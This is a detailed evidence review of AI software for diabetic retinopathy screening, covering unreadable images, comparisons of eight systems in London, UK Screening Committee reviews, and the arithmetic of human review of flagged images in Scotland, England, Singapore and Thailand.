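Unreadable images lead to many more referrals when clinics do not use dilating drops. The Stanford clinics never dilated patients' pupils, though staff could retake the photographs up to four times. The software rejected the images from 446 of 1,222 visits (36.5%) and flagged disease in 19% of the rest. The clinics referred patients in both groups, so nearly half of all visits led to a referral, mostly because of poor images. In the programme's previous phase, when specialists read the photographs, fewer than one in six visits led to a referral.

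A German study of undilated eyes obtained results for almost the same proportion of patients. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the software on 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg. Staff could not obtain a complete set of photographs from 92 patients, and the software rejected the images of another 228, which left 555 (63.4%) with a result. The study did not allow retakes after a rejection, so a clinic following the normal procedure would probably get results for more patients.

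Patients without results tended to be older. The average age was 46 for those who got a result, 61 for those whose images the software rejected, and 64 for those without a complete set of images. Pupils narrow with age and cataracts become more common, and both make the retina harder to photograph. Only 32% of patients with a pupil smaller than 3 mm got a result.

Some signs of serious disease were also associated with failed photography. Of 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% lacked a complete set of images, as did half of the 16 with documented macular oedema in that eye. These groups are small, and Hunfeld and colleagues did not separate the effects of disease and age, which overlap. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to treat an unreadable result as reassuring. For the same reason, accuracy calculated only from readable images can make a screening service look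 safer than it is.

With training, a medical student's share of rejected image sets fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a 196-day break. One nurse failed to obtain images from 15.8% of patients and another from 3.3%, although their patients may have differed. A primary care office that screens only occasionally may struggle to keep its operators in practice.

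Findings differ on how often the software rejects usable photographs. At Stanford, specialists could read nearly nine in ten of the sets that it rejected. In Karlsburg, only 5.1% of all available images were readable to ophthalmologists but not to the software. The Stanford readers could adjust brightness and contrast, which may explain part of the gap, and people also differ in how poor an image they are willing to grade. Specialists can still miss disease in images they are willing to grade. At Stanford, their consensus detected only 69.5% of referable disease in the visits with an in-person examination.

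The opposite error is rarer and more dangerous. In Karlsburg, 2.8% of all images were ones that the software graded but the ophthalmologists considered unreadable. Products also handle inadequate images differently. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, IDx-DR gave no result for a third of 1,716 patients, including those without the required photographs. A competing system, RetCAD, flagged images from 120 patients for exclusion but scored them anyway. A clinic using such a system needs a rule against treating those scores as valid results.

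Dilating the pupils is the most direct way to get readable images. In the pivotal trial, 23.6% of participants needed drops, and with them the software could read almost everyone's images. The drops take time to work and can trigger acute angle-closure glaucoma, a sudden rise in eye pressure, in people whose eyes are prone to it. Hunfeld and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which this happened to two of 6,760 people. For most patients, the small risk from dilation has to be weighed against a substantial chance of getting no result and needing another appointment.

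Many systems analyse images on remote servers, so they need a working connection as well as good photographs. *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Doshi and Shah, 2026) cites the deployment of Google's system in Thai clinics, described in a 2020 study by Beede and colleagues, as a case where connection failures interrupted results. Poor image quality can also prevent Google's software from producing a result. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, it could not grade retinopathy in 20.9% of 4,537 patients' photographs, while human graders rejected 13.1%.

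### What the software is not built to see

A negative result from IDx-DR applies only to diabetic retinopathy and macular oedema, and only to the parts of the retina in the photographs. The two photographs of each eye cover less than half the area of the traditional seven-photograph research standard. In Vienna, one patient had a haemorrhage in the far periphery that only ultra-widefield photography revealed. Of the 26 Karlsburg patients whose disease the software underestimated, an ophthalmologist reading the same photographs also underestimated it in 23, so the missed signs may have been outside the photographed area.

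Detection of other eye diseases is a larger gap. The Wisconsin readers found an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 of the 819 participants in the pivotal trial. The software gave six of them a negative result. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about a third of people with this sign have some form of glaucoma, so perhaps two of the six had the disease and would not have been referred. The readers also found drusen (small deposits under the retina) or related damage in 26 people, half of whom got a negative result. These signs can indicate age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision.

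The participants with these signs who got a positive result learned little more, because the report mentioned only diabetic retinopathy. An eye specialist could still find the other condition at the follow-up appointment. This happened at Stanford, where the software flagged a patient who had a blocked retinal vein but no diabetic retinopathy.

Abràmoff and colleagues defend the narrow scope by pointing out that good evidence supports screening for diabetic retinopathy, but not for glaucoma or macular degeneration. Software for those two diseases exists, and *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* describes its performance as robust. Adding it to a diabetic screening visit would find more disease, but would also produce more false alarms for conditions in which the benefit of screening is less certain.

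The trial also excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. Someone with these symptoms needs an eye examination whatever the software reports. Patients can easily miss this if the clinic tells them their "eye test" was normal.

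## Software as the first grader in a national programme

Unlike a family doctor's office that uses LumineticsCore, which has no graders of its own, a national screening programme employs many and can use software to triage images before any reach a grader. Scotland has screened this way since 2011. England has twice considered doing the same, but a person still reads every image set.

### How Scotland's autograder works

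Scotland's software is called iGradingM. It belongs to an older generation than the deep-learning systems that most companies now sell. Reviewers for the UK National Screening Committee describe the Scottish pathway in their report of March 2026:

1. Staff take one photograph of each eye. They use dilating drops only if small pupils have made the image inadequate.
2. iGradingM sorts the images into those with no disease, those with any retinopathy and those it cannot grade. Patients with no disease return to routine recall.
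3. A level 1 grader reads every image set that the software flagged or could not grade.
4. A level 2 grader reads the sets that the level 1 grader confirms as abnormal or ungradable.
5. A level 3 grader reads the sets that show more than mild retinopathy, or maculopathy. The final grade decides whether the patient goes back to recall, to digital surveillance or to hospital.

iGradingM flags any retinopathy, not just referable disease. This makes more work for graders but leaves a margin for error. If the software misses a single microaneurysm, the patient returns to routine recall, as they would have after human grading.

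The main evidence on missed disease comes from Fleming and colleagues (2024), as summarised by the committee's reviewers. Fleming and colleagues compared readings of 743 photographs from the Scottish graders' quality-assurance scheme, which deliberately includes many difficult and referable cases. The reference standard was the majority vote of a panel of seven to nine ophthalmologists.

| Reader | Missed, among images with disease or ungradable | Flagged, among images without disease |
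|---|---|---|
| iGradingM alone | 41 of 583 (7.0%) | 61 of 160 (38%) |
| iGradingM, then human graders | 42 of 583 (7.2%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| Individual human graders (46,443 readings) | 4.2% | 25% |

Human graders who checked the images the software flagged removed most of its false alarms, but they were never sent the 41 images it had cleared. Individual graders reading the same photographs missed a smaller share, so the reviewers rated iGradingM as less sensitive than human grading.

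Scotland probably misses a smaller share in everyday screening, where difficult images are less common. The figures also cover retinopathy of any severity, so they do not show how many of the 41 images had disease that needed a referral. They are even less useful for estimating workload, because iGradingM cleared only 19% of this unusual set and would clear far more in ordinary screening, where most patients have no retinopathy. The reviewers found no study that compared the accuracy of Scotland's whole pathway with that of an all-human one.

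Fleming and colleagues also tested a new deep-learning autograder. The reviewers left it out of their main comparison because it is not commercially available. They still name iGradingM as the system used in Scotland.

### The proposal for England

In 2024 the committee received a proposal to replace the primary grader in England's programme with software. Secondary graders would read every image set that the software flagged or failed to process, plus a random 10% of the sets it cleared. The rest of the pathway would not change.

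The English proposal goes further than Scotland's arrangement. In Scotland, a flagged image set goes first to a level 1 grader, the lowest level of human grader. Under the English proposal, it would go straight to a secondary grader. The committee's reviewers call these the filter role and the primary grader role. Software used as a filter reduces the number of image sets that primary graders read, while software used as the primary grader replaces them and sends its false alarms to more senior staff.

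| | England now | Filter role | Primary grader role |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | Primary grader | Software | Software |
| Next reading of flagged sets | Secondary grader in most cases | Primary grader | Secondary grader |
| Human readings of most cleared sets | One | None | None |

In either role, no human would read most of the image sets the software clears, so the proposal's safety depends mainly on how much serious disease the software misses.

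### Eight systems on the same images

Rudnicka and colleagues designed their North East London evaluation to answer that question. They invited 25 companies whose products had, or might have, the European safety mark for this class of medical software, and gave them 15 months to take part. Eight companies did. Those that did not included Google and the makers of IDx-DR, RetCAD and Scotland's GradingM, so the evaluation cannot show how Scotland's software compares with newer products. The researchers acknowledge that the eight products may also be better than average, because a company that expected poor results had a reason to decline.

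The researchers collected the images from every visit between January 2021 and December 2022, about 1.2 million photographs of 126,365 people. Each company submitted its software to a secure server, where the software processed the images offline. The human grades were stored in a separate location that the companies could not access, and no company had used these images to develop its product. One of the eight companies, NEC, also makes the programme's record-keeping software.

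Of 202,886 visits, 201,438 had complete grading. The reference standard was the final human grade in the worse eye. A software result counted as positive if the software found any retinopathy, could not assess the images or failed technically, since a programme would send all three to a human grader. The table orders the systems by the number of visits they would leave for human graders. Its sensitivity figures exclude visits whose final human grade was ungradable.

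| System | Sensitivity, referable disease | Sensitivity, proliferative disease | Flagged, among visits with no visible disease | All visits left for graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
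| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |

The eight systems detect similar proportions of serious disease but differ far more in how much they reduce graders' workload. All of them flagged at least 95.8% of proliferative disease and at least 96.7% of pre-proliferative disease (R2). Graders would still have to grade less than a quarter of visits with one system and nearly three-quarters with another.

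Each company's choice of cut-off explains some of this variation, and six of the eight products have a second approved setting for more severe disease. But cut-offs do not explain all of it, because EyeArt and DRISTi flagged almost the same share of visits, yet EyeArt found 98.2% of referable disease and DRISTi found 87.2%. A service choosing between these two at these settings would detect much more disease with EyeArt for about the same amount of reading.

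### Missed disease and saved work

MONA and EyeArt illustrate the trade-off between a lighter workload and fewer missed cases. The counts of missed cases below are approximate because they are calculated from published percentages.

| Over the two years | MONA | EyeArt |
|---|---|---|
| Visits flagged for graders | 45,860 | 97,671 |
| Visits cleared | 155,578 | 103,767 |
| Referable cases among those cleared | 3,870 | 430 |
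| Background retinopathy with maculopathy (R1 with M1) | 3,740 | 410 |
| Pre-proliferative (R2) | 60 | 10 |
| Proliferative (R3) | 60 | 10 |

With EyeArt, graders would have read about 52,000 more visits and found about 3,400 more referable cases, or one for every 15 extra visits. That looks like a good use of their time. For proliferative disease alone, graders would have had to read about a thousand extra visits to find each additional case.

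For both systems, nearly all the missed cases were in people with background retinopathy and early signs in the macula. These are also the cases human graders disagree about most. Some of these patients count as referable only because of reduced visual acuity, which the software had no information about.

Rudnicka and colleagues therefore tested a rule that sent every patient with visual acuity of 6/12 or worse to a human grader, whatever the software found. The lowest sensitivity for referable disease among the eight systems rose from 83.7% to about 87%. The researchers describe the increase in workload as slight, but under the rule every system flagged at least 35% of visits, which for MONA was a rise of at least 12 percentage points.

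The researchers also checked what had happened to patients with referable disease and good acuity whom the software would have cleared. Among the 18,887 referable cases with good acuity, the software would have missed 5 to 24 that human graders had referred urgently to hospital for retinopathy, depending on the system, and another 6 to 56 with other hospital referrals for retinopathy. Most of the missed patients had gone to local surveillance, with new photographs after one, three or six months.

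So a missed case usually meant delayed monitoring rather than delayed treatment, although 24 missed urgent referrals in two years at one programme is still a serious number. These counts leave out patients with reduced vision, so a service that adopted the software without the acuity rule could miss more urgent cases.

Software can also fail to flag photographs that are too poor to grade. Human graders' final decision was that 5,622 visits were ungradable. The published percentages imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of these visits but MONA only about 36%. MONA would therefore have given a normal result to some 3,600 people whose retinas the graders could not see properly. Software may be able to read some images that people cannot, but a service should still ask what share of ungradable visits a system flags before buying it, because the headline sensitivity excludes these patients.

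The saving would also be uneven across the workforce. Based on the final grades, secondary graders in North East London now read roughly 37% of visits, counting their sample of normal sets. If software took over as the primary grader, they would read about 30% with MONA, 54% with EyeArt and 76% with NEC. Total human reading would fall in every case because people would no longer do the primary reading, but a service that chose a sensitive system would need more secondary graders.

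### Whether the software matches primary graders

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems detected pre-proliferative and proliferative disease at least as well as primary graders. The graders had marked 95.4% of the pre-proliferative cases and 95.8% of the proliferative cases as referable.

That comparison favours the software. The software flags images that show any retinopathy or are unreadable, while the human figures count only the cases graders marked as referable. The fairer comparison counts any retinopathy the graders recorded, because those images still go to a second reader.

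Primary graders recorded at least some retinopathy in 99.4% of pre-proliferative cases and 98.4% of proliferative ones. Of the eight systems, only EyeArt and NEC did better on both. MONA and OphtAI did worse than the graders on proliferative disease, with confidence intervals that do not overlap theirs. The reference standard is biased towards the human graders, so the true gap may be smaller, but it is not safe to treat all eight systems as equal to a primary grader.

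The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers put primary graders' sensitivity for any referable disease at 94.6%. EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC exceeded this figure, and the other five systems fell short. A service that required software to match its primary graders could use one of these three, which would leave graders with between 48.5% and 73.5% of visits and save about a quarter to a half of first readings. In their conclusion, the London researchers cite a reduction in human grading of up to 80%, but only MONA comes close to that saving, and it misses about one referable case in six.

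Applying England's test for human graders, which requires 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for referable disease, would lead to a different choice of software. Only Remidio met both figures in London, at 87.0% and 80.9%, but it was less sensitive than the primary graders. EyeArt would fail with a specificity of 60.2%, partly because it flagged background retinopathy, which England's secondary graders have to read anyway. Sensitivity for serious disease and the total number of visits flagged are more useful measures for triage.

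### Differences by age and ethnicity

The researchers needed about 200,000 visits because proliferative disease is rare and they wanted to measure its detection separately in White, Black and south Asian patients. They chose North East London partly for its ethnic mix. White patients made 32% of the visits, Black patients 17% and south Asian patients 39%.

For pre-proliferative and proliferative disease, each system's sensitivity typically varied by less than 2 percentage points between ethnic groups. This is reassuring because differences in retinal pigment could in principle affect both the photographs and the software.

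Sensitivity differed more between ethnic groups for early macular disease, which led to differences in overall sensitivity for some products. Retmarker detected 87.6% of referable disease in White patients and 80.3% in Black patients, while DRISTi detected 91.0% and 83.9%. EyeArt's sensitivity varied by no more than one percentage point across all groups.

Among visits without referable disease, EyeArt's false positive rate was 48.1% for Black patients and 35.8% for White patients. DRISTi showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 37.8% and 54.4%. Part of the difference may come from how common background retinopathy is in each group. Under triage, a human grader reads these images before anyone contacts the patient, so false positives mainly take up staff time. In a clinic that refers patients on the software's result alone, the same gap would mean more unnecessary appointments for one group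 than another.

Performance varied more with age than with ethnicity. MONA detected 90.2% of referable disease in people under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. If ungradable visits also count as ones it should have flagged, its sensitivity in the oldest group falls to 59.1%, meaning it would have cleared about two in five of the older patients who needed human review. EyeArt's sensitivity fell only slightly, from 99.2% in the youngest group to 97.5% in the oldest, but it flagged 56.2% of the oldest patients without referable disease, compared with 32.4% of those aged 30 to 44.

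The likely reason is that photographs of older people are more often of poor quality. A system can flag these photographs, which gives human graders more work, or clear them, which risks missing disease. A service could keep human first grading for its oldest patients, although human graders also do worse with this group. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that such differences might require software tailored to the group.

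### The UK reviews of 2021 and 2026

Zhelev and colleagues wrote the first evidence review for the UK National Screening Committee in 2021. They found evidence that an earlier version of EyeArt was safe and cost-effective, but judged the overall evidence too limited to support widespread use. Results from one setting did not reliably apply to another, no trial had compared patients' outcomes under automated and human grading, and few researchers had asked patients or staff whether they found automated grading acceptable.

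In 2025 the committee said it wanted evidence of accuracy on past images, including any bias by ethnicity, age or sex, followed by studies of workload and the wider effect on patients in live use. A panel of stakeholders drew up a specification in the same year. It says software must be at least as sensitive as current practice for sight-threatening disease, but lists equal sensitivity for any retinopathy as desirable rather than essential.

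The 2026 review applied the committee's standard criteria for screening programmes.

| Criterion | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the test | Met for some systems | EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC matched primary graders' sensitivity in London, across age and ethnic groups |
| Clinical effectiveness | Not met | No randomised trial, and no study of software followed by England's levels of human grading |
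| Cost-effectiveness | Not met | No UK economic evaluation published since 2020 |

The reviewers found 72 relevant articles on accuracy and concentrated on seven, which made 25 direct comparisons between a system and human graders. All seven had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Only the London evaluation used ordinary English screening visits, so the favourable verdict depends heavily on a single programme. Even that evaluation was an imperfect match for national screening, because it included people already under surveillance, who have more disease than people attending routine screening, and because London's ethnic mix and deprivation differ from those elsewhere in the country.

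The reviewers assessed clinical effectiveness using four before-and-after studies, three from the United States and one from Spain. The studies measured outcomes such as how many patients attended screening and how many went on to a further examination. None measured vision loss or quality of life. The American clinics used software as the only grader, while family doctors in the Spanish programme consulted its answer before giving their own, so neither arrangement resembles the English proposal.

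The economic evidence is older, and prices, wages and the software have changed since it was gathered. The 2021 review included five evaluations, published between 2007 and 2017, of EyeArt, iGradingM and a version of Retmarker. They generally found the software cheaper than manual grading but less effective. Rudnicka and colleagues cite their own earlier estimate that triage could save the NHS £8 million to £10 million a year, and they too want new figures.

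The reviewers found enough evidence to try the software in working NHS services, but not to adopt it nationally. They would limit the trial to products that match primary graders' sensitivity without age or ethnic bias, and would allow the software to act as either a filter or the primary grader.

### Proceeding or waiting

The pressure to proceed comes from rising demand for screening. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers report that the number of UK adults with diabetes rose from 1.5 million in 2000 to 4.5 million in 2024. In England, a human grader has to read at least four photographs for each person screened. EyeArt would remove about half of the first readings and, on the London figures, would wrongly clear fewer proliferative cases than primary graders do.

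Advocates can also argue that no one can realistically meet the clinical-effectiveness criterion, which requires randomised trials showing less illness or death. The reviewers concede that such a trial might fail to detect a difference, because the UK programmes already miss very little sight-threatening disease and retinopathy takes years to damage vision. They suggest that comparing accuracy may be a reasonable compromise. Some of the missing evidence, such as the effect on staff and costs, can only come from a service that is using the software.

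The argument for waiting is that the London researchers tested software on stored images without changing any patient's care. Nobody yet knows how secondary graders would respond to many more false alarms, or whether a system would stay as accurate with another programme's cameras and patients. A flaw in a national system would also affect every patient it screened, not just one grader's share of the images. The published results for EyeArt 3.0.0 may not hold for later versions. Patients and members of the public who advised the reviewers also worried about the lack of UK data and the wide differences between systems, and they asked for pilots and clear information for patients.

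These objections apply more to an immediate national switch than to a trial. In a trial, a service could have people reread more than the usual 10% of cleared sets, which would reveal missed disease early. Starting with the filter role would be even more cautious, since primary graders would still be there to handle the false alarms. The choice of product matters at least as much as the role. The evidence is considerably stronger for EyeArt than for MONA, but a general approval of "automated grading" would cover both.

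The UK National Screening Committee advises all four UK countries and does not recommend automated grading in any of their programmes, although Scotland had used it for ten years before the first review. The committee opened a consultation on the new evidence in May 2026 (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026) and planned to consider the responses before updating its recommendation. The consultation closed on 3 August. No new recommendation appears to have followed by early October, so England keeps human primary graders for now.

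## What human review of flagged images can and cannot correct

The London evaluation measured what eight systems flagged. In a working programme, people would then review the flagged images. Their review can remove most of the software's false alarms, but it cannot detect disease in images the software has cleared, and reviewers will also dismiss some of the real disease the software found.

### How the two readings combine

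When people review only positives, a programme refers a patient only if the software flags the images and the reviewer agrees. The accuracy of the whole process is therefore a product:

- Combined sensitivity = the software's sensitivity × the reviewer's sensitivity on the cases the software flagged.
- Combined false-positive rate = the software's false-positive rate × the share of its false alarms that the reviewer confirms.

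When a reviewer sees only the images the software flags, the combined sensitivity is the software's sensitivity multiplied by the reviewer's sensitivity on those images. It therefore cannot exceed the software's sensitivity, and it falls if the reviewer dismisses any true cases. The combined false-positive rate, which is 100% minus the specificity, is likewise the software's rate multiplied by the reviewer's rate on the flagged images. The purpose of the review is to lower this rate.

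Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 1,200 have referable disease. The software has a sensitivity of 98.2% and a false-positive rate of 39.8%, as EyeArt had in North East London. The reviewer is hypothetical, with an assumed sensitivity and specificity of 95%. The table also shows how this reviewer would perform without the software.

| | Software alone | Software, then reviewer | Reviewer alone |
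|---|---|---|---|
| Referable cases missed | 22 | 81 | 60 |
| Needless referrals | 3,502 | 175 | 440 |
| Referrals that are correct | 25% | 86% | 72% |
| People whose images a human reads | 0 | 4,681 | 10,000 |

Review prevents about 3,300 needless referrals but adds 59 missed cases, or one for every 56 referrals avoided. Most of the cases missed after review are ones the software flagged and the reviewer dismissed. A programme would miss fewer cases with better reviewers than with more sensitive software.

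Few services would use this software without a reviewer, because it would refer nearly half of all patients to a specialist. A cut-off this low suits triage, where a false alarm takes a few minutes of a grader's time. For autonomous use, a maker would normally choose a higher cut-off and accept more missed disease. With the accuracy IDx-DR achieved in its pivotal trial, software working alone would miss 154 of the 1,200 cases and make 818 needless referrals.

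Both numbers are worse than those for the sensitive software followed by a reviewer. Review lowers sensitivity at any given cut-off, but it lets a programme use a lower cut-off than would otherwise be practical, so the programme may find more disease overall. The comparison is rough because the London and IDx-DR figures come from different patients and reference standards.

### Reading the cleared images as well

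Reviewers can catch cases that the software missed if they also read the images it cleared. If the programme accepted every positive from the software and had a reviewer read only the negatives, the reviewer would find about 21 of the 22 missed cases but add 265 needless referrals to the software's 3,502. If the reviewer instead read every image and made every decision, the results would be the same as for the reviewer alone, with 60 missed cases and 440 needless referrals.

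A programme can also reread a sample of the negatives, as the English proposal would. In this example, a random 10% would be 532 people, about two of whom would have referable disease. Rereading their images would help those two patients and leave about 20 others undetected. Such a sample is meant to estimate how much disease the software misses, and even that requires a large programme or a long period to collect enough cases.

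### When people and software make the same mistakes

The worked example assumes the reviewer is equally accurate on images the software flags and images it clears. But a faint haemorrhage or a blurred photograph may mislead both the software and the reviewer.

Shared errors have little effect on the number of missed cases. The reviewer would miss 60 cases if they read every patient's images. If the software's 22 missed cases were all among those 60, the two together would miss 60, and if there were no overlap, they would miss 82. The table's figure of 81 is therefore close to the worst case for this reviewer.

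The number of false alarms depends more on whether the reviewer and the software make the same errors. A reviewer reading everyone's images would wrongly refer 440 people. If the software had flagged all 440, all of them would still be referred, instead of 175. Shared errors also make it less useful to review the images the software graded negative, because a reviewer who misses the same 22 cases as the software would recover none of them.

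The Korean triage simulation suggests that the software and specialists tend to raise false alarms on the same images. The published percentages imply that one specialist wrongly marked 34 images as diabetic retinopathy. The software flagged 13 of them. It flagged at most about 1.5% of all images without the disease, so if its errors had been unrelated to the specialist's, it would have flagged fewer than one of the 34 on average. It also flagged 19 of the 40 images that another specialist wrongly marked. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct, because the reference standard was the agreement of the other two specialists, who could both have missed real disease.

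The missed cases varied more, and included some images that all three specialists had marked as referable. Park and colleagues examined images that the software had cleared of every disease it screened for. The specialists had labelled five of these as diabetic retinopathy. Three showed moderate disease, one of them with an imaging artefact. The fourth showed advanced disease with scar tissue and new vessels, and the fifth showed old laser scars from treated proliferative disease. The specialists recognised the disease in these images, but under triage no one would have looked at them.

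Lowering the cut-off recovered much of this loss with little extra reading. Park and colleagues repeated the simulation with a cut-off meant to catch 99.5% of disease instead of 99%. The specialists' sensitivity then fell by about 1 percentage point instead of about 3, while the share of images they had to read rose from 7–8% to 8–9%. For age-related macular degeneration, the same change increased the reading load more and barely improved sensitivity.

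### Singapore's choice of semi-automated grading

Singapore compared manual, semi-automated and fully automated grading before deciding how to use software in its national programme. Ta, Goh and colleagues (2022) describe the programme's development in *Two Singapore public healthcare AI applications for national screening programs*. From 2010, nurses at neighbourhood clinics photographed patients' eyes without dilating drops and sent the images to a central reading centre. A primary grader read every set and passed those with signs of retinopathy to a more skilled secondary grader.

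In that manual system, secondary graders saw only the images that primary graders had flagged, so they could not correct cases the primary graders had missed. Replacing the primary grader with software kept this limit but changed which cases were missed.

The software, SELENA+, combines three neural networks and also looks for signs of glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (Xie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) modelled the cost of screening 39,006 patients from 2015 under each arrangement.

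| Arrangement | Reads every image set | Reads the positives | Cost per patient per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Primary grader | Secondary grader | US$77 |
| Semi-automated | SELENA+ | Secondary grader | US$62 |
| Fully automated | SELENA+ | Nobody | US$66 |

Full automation removes all grading costs, but it was more expensive overall than keeping the secondary grader. The software raised more false alarms than the graders did, and without a reviewer each of these led to an appointment with an ophthalmologist. According to Insight's *AI retinopathy screening cheaper than human grading*, semi-automated screening, which kept the secondary grader, cut grading costs by 74%, and a human grader took about two minutes per image. The remaining 26% was less than the cost of the unnecessary appointments that the secondary grader prevented.

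The $4 gap is small enough that local prices could reverse it. Review saves money only if reading the flagged images costs less than the appointments it prevents. In the worked example, 4,681 readings prevent about 3,330 needless appointments, so review saves money if a reading costs less than about 70% of the price of an appointment. If the software wrongly flagged only 5% of healthy people, 1,618 readings would prevent 418 appointments, and a reading would have to cost less than about a quarter of the price of an appointment. The economic case for human review is therefore weaker when the software is more specific or graders are expensive.

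Xie and colleagues carried out a cost-minimisation analysis, which looks for the cheapest option on the assumption that patients do equally well under all of them. That assumption slightly favours human review. With the same software and cut-off, the semi-automated arrangement misses at least as much disease as full automation, and treating patients later because their disease was missed could be costly. The effect is probably small if secondary graders rarely dismiss real disease, but a comparison of screening costs alone cannot rule it out.

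In a live pilot covering 1,712 patients, SELENA+ had a sensitivity of 94.7% and a specificity of 82.2% for referable disease, compared with 98.9% and 97.2% for human graders. The two sensitivities are consistent with 90 and 94 detected cases out of 95, a difference of about four cases. The difference in specificity is much larger, but a secondary grader can correct the false positives. If the grader recognised 98.9% of the true cases the software flagged, the combined sensitivity would be about 94%. The software was more sensitive than the graders to vision-threatening disease, for which a missed case matters most.

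Ta and colleagues report that Singapore chose the semi-automated arrangement and extended it to all 23 public polyclinics from January 2022. Nearly all reports reach the clinic within 30 minutes, and two-thirds within 15, so a human check need not cause a long wait. Synapxe, the country's health-technology agency, says in *About SELENA+* that the programme now serves more than 100,000 patients a year, and expects that number to double by 2050.

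Xie and colleagues projected savings of $15 million a year by 2050, when Singapore may have a million people with diabetes. They multiplied the $15 saved per patient by the whole diabetic population, which assumes that everyone attends screening each year. The projection also assumes that the relationship between wages, appointment costs and the software's false-positive rate will stay the same for 30 years, which is unlikely.

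### Specialists who over-read an autonomous system

Dow and colleagues calculated what would have happened at the Stanford clinics if their most experienced retina specialist had over-read every positive IDx-DR result before the clinic referred the patient. They compared the outcome with the findings of a later in-person examination.

| | IDx-DR alone | IDx-DR, then specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 95.5% |
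| Specificity | 60.3% | 98.2% |
| Positives that were correct | 47.7% | 95.5% |

The specialist confirmed all 21 true cases that the software had flagged and rejected nearly all of its 23 false alarms. The software missed one other case, which a review of only flagged images could not catch. This is close to the best result such a review can produce, because it removed almost all the needless referrals without reducing the software's sensitivity.

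Other reviewers would probably not do as well. A reviewer who recognised only 69.5% of the flagged cases, the share of disease that the Stanford consensus readings detected, would lower combined sensitivity to about 66%. The consensus also missed disease in five patients whom both the software and the examination had identified, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that it changed the single specialist's diagnosis in only two of 80 cases. With so few cases of disease, the safest conclusion is that over-reading greatly reduced false alarms, but that how much disease it caused to be missed remains uncertain.

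The software's own sensitivity is also uncertain. If it was closer to the reweighted estimate of 80%, the combined sensitivity would be 80% at most.

Dow and colleagues also had specialists read the image sets that IDx-DR had rejected as unreadable. One specialist could interpret most of them, but a consensus of specialists accepted only 77.7%. With this extra step, over nine in ten visits produced a result.

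Having a specialist read the photographs that the software rejects saves many appointments, but a specialist who accepts poor images too readily can miss disease. If the specialist calls a rejected set normal, the patient loses the examination that the software's rejection would have led to. Among the 35 eyes that neither the software nor the specialist could read, but which an ophthalmologist could assess in person, three had more than mild disease.

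### Specialists who read every image in Thailand

A larger study in Thailand, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), tested Google's software with 7,651 patients in the national screening programme. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, describes this as the first time the programme had used the system at the point of care in real time. Regional retina specialists over-read every image, including those the software graded negative.

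The specialists had a sensitivity of 84.8%, significantly lower than the software's, and a specificity of 95.5%, almost the same as the software's. If patients were referred only when both agreed, the combined sensitivity could not have exceeded 84.8%. Under such a rule, the less sensitive of the two sets the limit, whether that is the reviewer or the software.

Review would also have been less useful in Thailand, where about 79% of the software's positives were correct, compared with 48% at Stanford. Specialists there had far fewer false alarms to remove for each true case they might wrongly dismiss. They would have done best to look for disease among the negatives, with a referral whenever either the software or a specialist graded an image positive. That rule can only maintain or raise the software's sensitivity. But someone would have to read every image, and the specialists' false alarms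 would be added to the software's.

Over-reading was valuable at Stanford, where dark, undilated photographs may have contributed to many false alarms and a highly skilled specialist did the checking. With more specific software and less sensitive reviewers, the same policy could have removed more true cases than a programme would accept, so over-reading cannot serve as a safeguard everywhere.

### Missed disease that nobody looked for

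Studies of semi-automated grading often examine positive results thoroughly but barely check negative ones. In *Screening Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Using a Semi-automated Deep Learning Algorithm Assisted Approach*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021) tested one system on 121,478 photographs from annual health checks of government employees in Guangzhou. They counted only pre-proliferative and proliferative retinopathy as referable. Human graders read each image the software flagged together with all the other images from the same person.

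Reading the whole set of a patient's images is a sensible precaution because graders may find disease that the software missed in the other eye or in the other photograph of the same eye. It does not help patients if the software clears all their images. The limit on sensitivity therefore applies per patient, whereas the study counted individual images.

In the first round of 33,115 images, the software flagged 480. Graders confirmed disease in 191 and rejected 289. More than a third of the false alarms showed retinal damage from severe short-sightedness, and over a quarter were normal retinas with photographic artefacts. A trained grader can usually tell these apart from diabetic retinopathy. Another 28 showed age-related macular degeneration and eight showed blocked retinal vessels. A reviewer who cancelled one of these referrals because the patient had no diabetic disease could have left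 another eye problem untreated.

Graders also read 2,124 of the nearly 32,000 images that the software had classified as negative, and found disease in seven. Of the images they read, 1,500 were a random sample and 624 came from people who had another image flagged. Wang and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97% based on this partial check.

The true sensitivity depends heavily on where those seven missed images came from. If all were in the random sample, there would be about 146 missed images in the full set, and the software would have detected only 57% of the images with disease. If all seven came from people with another flagged image, the published estimate could be about right, but finding no missed disease in a sample of 1,500 would still be compatible with about 60 missed images among the rest. The published specificity of 87.9% is too low. The 289 false alarms came from about 32,000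 images without referable disease, so the software wrongly flagged only about 1% of them.

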